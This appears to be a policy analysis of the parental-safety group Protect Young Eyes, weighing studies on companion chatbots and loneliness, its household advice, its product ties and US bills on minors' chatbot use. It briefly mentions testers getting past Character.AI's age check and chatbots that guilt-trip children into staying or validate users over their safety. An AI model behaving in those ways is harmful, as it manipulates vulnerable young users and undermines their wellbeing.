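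The largest of the three experiments tested ChatGPT, not a companion app. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults, with an average age of about 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. On average, participants ended up slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The experiment had no group that went without a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the season.

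People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers controlled for how they scored on these measures at the start. This is the finding most helpful to PYE, but it is a correlation. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. People who were getting lonelier for other reasons may have talked more.

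Studies that follow people for longer have the same difficulty. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being, much as PYE would predict, but the effect was tiny. Early use one standard deviation above average predicted, through continued use, well-being about 0.03 of a standard deviation lower a year later. Zhang and colleagues also measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot reduced time with friends or people used it because they already had less of that time.

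A second year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, and its results depended on the measure. More social use of chatbots predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, the order was reversed, and people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

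Other findings suggest benefits. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults that linked companion use to higher well-being, most strongly among the lonely, though this too is a correlation. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, finds stronger evidence of short-term relief from chatbots built to deliver therapy, which are a different product from Character.AI's companion characters. The reviewers consider dependence and the displacement of human contact documented in some groups of users, but nobody has yet measured how far companions cause them across a population.

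The evidence on minors comes mostly from surveys and personal accounts. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Among the daily users, 42% said a month without AI would be hard. The questions covered every kind of AI, including search summaries and homework tools, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that lonely children may be turning to AI for support.

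Prinstein told the Senate that studies of adolescents consistently link AI companionship with loneliness and worse mental health. For this, he cited one unpublished manuscript whose title refers to young adults.

Personal accounts show what dependence can look like. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues analysed 318 posts on a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17 (*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, 2025). The posters described lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. People with a problem are more likely to write about it, so the posts can't show how common these problems are. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a wider analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, found themes including emotional support as well as attachment and harm.

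On this evidence, some minors become dependent on companion chatbots, and lonely or anxious ones are probably most at risk. That can justify a parent saying no, especially when the benefits for teenagers are just as uncertain. PYE's verdict is a judgement about how much risk to accept before better studies exist, though PYE presents it as a finding about adolescent brains.

### Five layers at home

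PYE organises its household advice in five layers. The relationships layer involves asking children what they know about companions and promising to listen calmly to the answer. The WiFi layer involves using the router to block companion websites and cut off the internet at night. The devices layer covers approving app downloads on phones and tablets, and blocking web addresses on computers. The location layer is a rule against being online in bedrooms at night, when PYE warns of a "toxic trio" of bedrooms, boredom and darkness. The apps layer would normally cover settings inside an app, but PYE considers it less relevant here because it advises against companion apps entirely.

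Download approval is free and means a child needs permission to install anything from the app store. On Apple devices, a parent sets up Family Sharing and turns on "Ask to Buy" for the child. On Android, the parent opens Family Link and sets purchase and download approval to "All Content".

The layers are easiest to see working together when a child can reach a chatbot without an app. For example, a 14-year-old might hear about a companion website at school and try to open it on her laptop that evening.

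Download approval does nothing, because the browser is already on the laptop. If her parents have blocked the site on the router, the page won't load over the home WiFi, but she could connect the laptop to a phone's mobile data or find a similar site her parents don't know about. A block on the laptop itself would still work over mobile data, but it wouldn't stop her from using unlisted sites either, and her parents may not be able to add one if the laptop belongs to her school. The location rule keeps the laptop out of her bedroom at night but doesn't restrict her use of it in the afternoon.

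If she reaches the site, its own age check may be the last barrier, and PYE's testers easily got past the one at Character.AI.

None of the technical layers helps if a child borrows a friend's phone or uses a companion inside a service her parents allow, such as ChatGPT. In the sample that Kim and colleagues recruited online, 94% of the children had used a general-purpose chatbot and 58% a companion app, so a family that blocks only companion sites leaves the more common product available. Only conversation covers these cases, and it depends on the child being willing to talk. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots* lists guidance that encourages clinicians to approach teenagers' use of chatbots for mental health support with "balanced neutrality". Parents who have already forbidden every companion may find it harder to take that tone.

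PYE intends its seven-day rule for apps in general. The parent uses the app for a week on an account with the child's age, looks at the advertisements, checks whether strangers can make contact, and then asks, "Do I want my child to experience what I did?" This should work well for a game, which shows most players much the same thing. But a companion chatbot adapts to what each user writes, so a parent who asks it polite questions for a week may see very different responses from those a lonely teenager would get. The rule also fails at sign-up for an app such as Character.AI, which would have turned away a parent who truthfully entered a 13-year-old's birthday.

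### AngelQ and other product ties

PYE does not ask families to avoid AI altogether. In the newsletter promoting the guide, it offers to explain how to "use AI for good", and in the guide it talks of preparing children for an AI world. PYE also recommends AngelQ, the children's AI product that McKenna advises.

McKenna disclosed his role as an adviser when he praised the app in May 2025, but "adviser" can mean a paid position, an unpaid one or a share in the company, and a parent weighing the recommendation would want to know which. The August guide doesn't mention AngelQ, so it is not a direct advertisement for a rival product, but McKenna still has a tie to one company in a market whose other products he warns parents about. Parents can reasonably ask the guide's own questions about AngelQ, starting with whether it talks to a child as a friend would, and would benefit from a review by someone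 with no connection to the company.

In its Character.AI review, PYE also promotes the Gryphon router beside its advice on WiFi, quoting a parenting website's praise for it and saying that McKenna uses the same one. There is no evidence that PYE earns a commission on sales, but it doesn't say in the review whether it does, so readers can't tell whether the recommendation is paid.

PYE is more open about selling its own work. The guide ends by inviting parents with more questions to order McKenna's book, *5 Habits of the Tech-Ready Family*, which it describes as "supported by science" and "biblical truth". The review and the newsletter also promote its membership, course and talks. Because PYE earns money from worried parents, it has some reason to keep them worried. However, its most useful advice on companions is free. It tells parents to talk to the child, keep devices out of the bedroom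 at night and turn on download approval.

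## Support for laws on chatbots and minors, 2025 to 2026

In its August 2025 guide, PYE calls parents "the front lines" because law-making is slow. It has also asked lawmakers to act, opposing a federal freeze on state AI laws, calling for age limits on companions and campaigning for age checks in app stores. Its work on legislation is narrower than its warnings might suggest. There is no record of it endorsing the GUARD Act in Congress or Senate Bill 760 in Michigan, the two bills most relevant to the age limit it wants.

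### The freeze on state AI laws

In June 2025, the Senate was considering a budget bill with a provision that would have preempted state AI laws by barring states from enforcing them for ten years. On 27 June, PYE joined Fairplay, Common Sense Media and many other groups in asking congressional leaders of both parties to remove the provision. The groups warned that it would block state measures on "hyper-sexualized AI companions" and cited the Wall Street Journal's tests of Meta's chatbots.

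Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then shortened the freeze to five years and exempted child-safety laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On 30 June, PYE and more than 130 other signatories told the Senate that the exemption would protect very little. They argued that a law written for chatbots burdens them by design, so companies could challenge almost any such law in court. They also said the freeze would not produce uniform rules, because it applied only to states that accepted a share of $500 million in federal money, and many would turn it down. The Senate removed the freeze the next day by 99 votes to 1.

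The signatories of both letters wanted states to remain free to set an age limit on AI companions, but neither letter asked for one. McKenna leads two of the signatories on each letter, PYE and the Better Tech Project. The coalition was large, so PYE's share of the credit is presumably small.

In February 2026, Protect Young Eyes (PYE) used its newsletter to criticise the White House's conduct over HB 286, a Utah bill on child safety and catastrophic risks. Axios had reported that the team of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was privately trying to kill the bill. PYE called this "a really bad look" and complained that Washington was siding with business instead of families. PYE did not explain what HB 286 would require or ask readers to support it.

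### An age limit in principle

Protect Young Eyes (PYE) makes its clearest call for an age limit in the August 2025 guide. It quotes the educator Mandy McLean, who wrote that policymakers must create and enforce age restrictions on AI companions, "backed by real consequences", and adds, "We agree." Since PYE wants minors kept off companions, it evidently means a minimum age of 18. The guide does not specify how a company should check a user's age, what the penalty should be or whether a parent could make an exception.

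To show that such restrictions had begun, PYE mentions that Illinois had joined Nevada and Utah in banning AI companions as therapists. But those laws concern AI that offers therapy, not the user's age.

### Age checks in app stores

The App Store Accountability Act is the only legislation on age checks that PYE clearly supports by name. Rep. James's office lists PYE among the federal bill's supporters in *App Store Accountability Act Supporting Organizations*, and again lists the Better Tech Project separately. In February 2026, McKenna told newsletter readers that he was proud to testify for the Act, which he credited to the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition. On 6 March, Protect Young Eyes (2026) submitted written testimony for Maryland's version, HB 1179.

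Under the Act, an app store must find out whether an account holder is a minor. When a 14-year-old tries to install Character.AI, the store asks her parent and blocks the download until the parent agrees. The store also tells the developer her age group, so the app no longer has to rely on the birthday she types in. The federal bill applies to stores with more than 5 million US users, according to a summary from Sen. Lee's office, *App Store Accountability Act*. Daily Citizen's *Proposed ‘App Store Accountability’ Act Would Force Apps and App Stores* explains that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill and that states could also sue. A developer that acted in good faith would not be liable if a store failed to supply the age data.

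This would close the gap that PYE found in the age check of Character.AI's phone app, but not the one on its website. Because a website needs no download, the app store would not ask a parent for approval or send the site the child's age. PYE warns in its guide that companions are often websites too, but McKenna did not raise this problem in Maryland. A parent who had approved Instagram also would not necessarily get a separate request about the chatbots inside it, although Meta would know the child's age group.

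The Act also sets no minimum age for companion chatbots. A parent who thinks Replika is harmless can approve it for a 13-year-old, which PYE says no parent should do. McKenna's Maryland testimony does not mention chatbots. He argued that children use about 40 apps a week, that app stores are the natural place to check all of them, and that developers could then turn on safety settings for every minor automatically.

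His support for the Act also puts him on the same side as Meta, a company he often criticizes. ACT (2026), a trade group for app makers, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Meta "actively championed" the bill. Meta has an interest in it because Apple and Google would do the age checking. ACT has an interest too, since its members would have to act on the ages they received. ACT prefers a rival bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act.

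### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would do at the federal level what PYE asks for in its guide. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in the Senate in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require companies to verify users' ages. It would also require all chatbots to tell users that they are not human.

The bill's reach depends on what counts as a companion. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) summarises the category as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. Character.AI and Replika fit that description easily. ChatGPT might too, depending on how much weight a court gave to what it was designed for.

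A revised version of the bill raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the bill. Federal and state officials could both enforce it. *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), from Moore's office, says the bill's criminal penalties would apply to companies that let minors use companions that solicit or produce sexual content. The bill's supporters say in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* that companies would also be criminally accountable when a product pushes minors to self-harm.

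The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version the same day. As of early December 2026, there is no record of a vote by the full Senate or House.

NCOSE, PYE's partner on the device-filter laws, openly supports the GUARD Act. The office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) published NCOSE's endorsement of the House version, and NCOSE celebrated the Senate committee's decision in *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee*. NCOSE's endorsement isn't evidence that PYE has taken a position, though PYE may well agree.

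### Michigan's SB 760

Senator Dayna Polehanki, a Democrat and former teacher, introduced SB 760, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, in McKenna's home state on 17 December 2025. California's AB 1064 had a similar name and purpose, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots.

The Michigan bill began as a conditional ban. According to the automated summary in BillTrack50's *MI SB0760* (2025), it defined a companion as a generative AI system that can remember past interactions, ask about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue. An operator could not offer one to a minor if it could potentially do any of the following:

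- encourage self-harm or illegal activity
- provide unauthorised mental health therapy
- engage in sexually explicit interactions
- put validating the user ahead of the user's safety

In principle, a company could keep serving minors by building a safe enough companion. But the word "potentially" could lead a strict court to turn the conditional ban into a nearly complete one, because a language model can produce an almost unlimited range of replies and no developer can prove that none will be harmful.

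The attorney general could seek $25,000 per violation, and a minor who suffered actual harm, or the minor's guardian, could sue. Unlike the GUARD Act, the bill would not require operators to verify ages, according to BillTrack50's summary, although the summary is oddly worded on this point and refers to a change at the start of 2027.

The Senate then amended the bill, possibly substantially. MichiganVotes' *2025 Senate Bill 760* (2025) shows that senators adopted a substitute text in March 2026, and its current description of the bill refers to "certain chatbots" where the original referred to companion chatbots. LegiPlex's *Michigan Senate Bill SB0760* (2025), another automated summary, seems to describe the new text, which would cover "advanced chatbots" capable of ongoing, adaptive interaction and require operators to get a parent's consent to use a minor's personal data for training or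 for companionship features. If that is right, the Senate moved at least part of the bill from prohibition towards parental permission, and further from what PYE wants. The sponsors still described it as a bill to make dangerous chatbots inaccessible to children.

Michigan's chatbot bill passed the state Senate 20–17 on 29 April 2026, the day before the GUARD Act's committee vote. It was part of a four-bill package called Kids Over Clicks, whose other bills deal with social media feeds, privacy and account settings. The package won a few Republican votes, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan Senate passes ‘Kids Over Clicks’ bill targeting social media addiction* (2026), then went to a committee of the Republican-led House. In mid-October, parents and legislators were still urging the House to pass it, as Dwyer (2026) reported in *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive'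 social media feeds*. There is no record of a House vote since. If the chatbot bill does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

PYE's silence is more surprising in Michigan than in Washington. *Keep Michigan Kids Safe Online* (2026), Michigan Senate Democrats' account of the 4 March hearing on SB 760, names witnesses including a nurse practitioner, a law professor and a lawyer from Common Sense Media, but nobody from PYE. It also mentions unnamed "parent advocates". McKenna's newsletter nine days before the hearing promoted the App Store Accountability Act and listed several talks in Michigan, but didn't mention SB 760.

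### Free speech and identity checks

ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, accuses the GUARD Act's supporters of "trampling free speech". Under the act, minors would lose access to mostly lawful conversations, and adults would have to prove their age to have them. NetChoice (2026), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told Michigan senators that SB 760 was also constitutionally flawed.

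Joel Thayer (2025), of the Digital Progress Institute, took the opposite view at a House hearing that December. He was defending the App Store Accountability Act and other House bills, but his argument would also help the GUARD Act. He argued that the Supreme Court, in ruling against TikTok in January 2025, rejected the idea that merely regulating an algorithm raises a First Amendment question. That overstates the decision, because the justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the law because of the government's national-security concerns.

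Supporters have a better precedent in the Court's June 2025 decision to uphold Texas's age checks for pornography sites. That decision should help a state that wants to keep minors away from sexual chatbots, but it helps less with a chatbot that offers only friendship, because the Court relied on the states' long-standing power to keep sexual material from children. The early ruling in Megan Garcia's case doesn't settle the matter either.

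PYE has its own argument for regulating app stores, but not for a ban. McKenna told Maryland's legislators that accepting an app's terms is a contract, and that HB 1179 would simply have stores "obey the law by receiving consent". That argument does not apply to the GUARD Act, under which a parent's consent would make no difference.

EFF's main privacy objection is that a company can't identify the minors among its users without checking everyone's age. EFF warned that the original GUARD Act would require many AI companies to collect sensitive identity data. The bill calls for age verification that preserves privacy, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Adults would still have to give someone some proof of age. Fairplay supports the bill's aim but asked the sponsors to tailor the age checks more closely to dangerous features.

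McKenna's reply on privacy, one of PYE's more developed arguments, was that app stores already hold ages and family links through Apple's Family Sharing and Google's Family Link, and would pass only anonymised age information to developers. One check at the store would expose less data than a separate check by every app. But the age signal isn't anonymous in the ordinary sense if the developer can attach it to an account that already has a name or email address. McKenna also did not address the trade-off between passing on any false birth dates the stores already hold and collecting new evidence from millions of adults to verify their ages properly.

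### Definitions and useful tools

Critics of the GUARD Act find its definition of covered chatbots too broad, while supporters find it too narrow. Before the committee vote, EFF argued that the bill could require age gates even for search engines that use AI. Fairplay wanted the definition strengthened to cover the wide array of chatbots already causing harm. A narrow definition would miss ChatGPT and Meta AI, which can act like companions if a user wants, but a broad one could cover a shop's customer-service bot.

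NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that tech companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempted some of their key products. Objections to vague wording can be sound even when the companies making them stand to gain, but legislators have good reason to ask which products a proposed exemption would protect.

Protect Young Eyes has not proposed a legal definition of companion chatbots. Its guide describes them as software made "specifically to create relationships" and contrasts them with ChatGPT. A law based on that description would exclude customer-service bots, but it would also exclude some of the products that worry the group most, including Meta AI.

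A ban could deprive minors of something useful. ITIF says companions can serve as tutors, coaches and therapists, and give young people a low-pressure way to practise social skills. The Common Sense Media survey gives the last point some support. PYE responds that teenagers need to practise on "real people". The evidence isn't enough to show which is right, though ITIF's case is weakest on companions as therapists.

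Fairplay would prefer to prohibit features that maximise engagement at the expense of young people's wellbeing, which could avoid some of this loss. Children could still use a chatbot tutor, but chatbots couldn't guilt-trip them when they try to log off.

### Parents and the CHATBOT Act

Opponents also say these bills take decisions away from parents. EFF says the GUARD Act gives parents no choice, and ITIF says it cuts them "out of the equation". Reason Foundation's *Michigan’s “Kids Over Clicks” bills would replace parental oversight with government rules* (2026) makes the same objection in its title. But if LegiPlex's summary is correct, SB 760 now gives parents a say over companionship features.

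Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, has answered this objection in House committee testimony about the internet in general. She argued that children can get online in thousands of ways, and that the tools parents have are easy to get around and do nothing about addictive design. She also described "collective group harms", which one family can't prevent alone. A child kept off an app still goes to a school where everyone else uses it. This is a strong case against relying on parental controls alone, but a weaker one for overriding a parent who has tried a companion with her child and judged it harmless.

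When reporters asked about criticism of the Michigan package, Polehanki replied, "What do we do? Nothing?" Critics have proposed alternatives. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules, a concern supporters of the 2025 freeze had also raised.

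The CHATBOT Act, another federal bill, comes closer to this approach because it relies on parental controls. It gives parents a role that the GUARD Act denies them, but EFF opposes it too. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that Congress would impose one way of supervising children on all families. EFF, then, opposes federal control over how families use chatbots, whether Congress bans companions or dictates how parents supervise their children.

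Congress has not settled on an approach. The House passed the KIDS Act, a broader child-safety package, 267–117 on 29 June 2026 (Godoy, 2026, *US House passes youth online safety legislation*). On 5 August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some aimed at chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

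PYE has no known position on the CHATBOT Act, and its principles give it reasons both to support and to oppose the act. It praises the App Store Accountability Act for protecting parental rights, which suggests it would welcome more control for parents. But McKenna told Maryland's legislators that safety settings should be on by default for all minors, not just for those whose parents have "the ability and resources to navigate complex features". This suggests PYE would consider parental controls inadequate if they didn't protect children until a parent turned them on.
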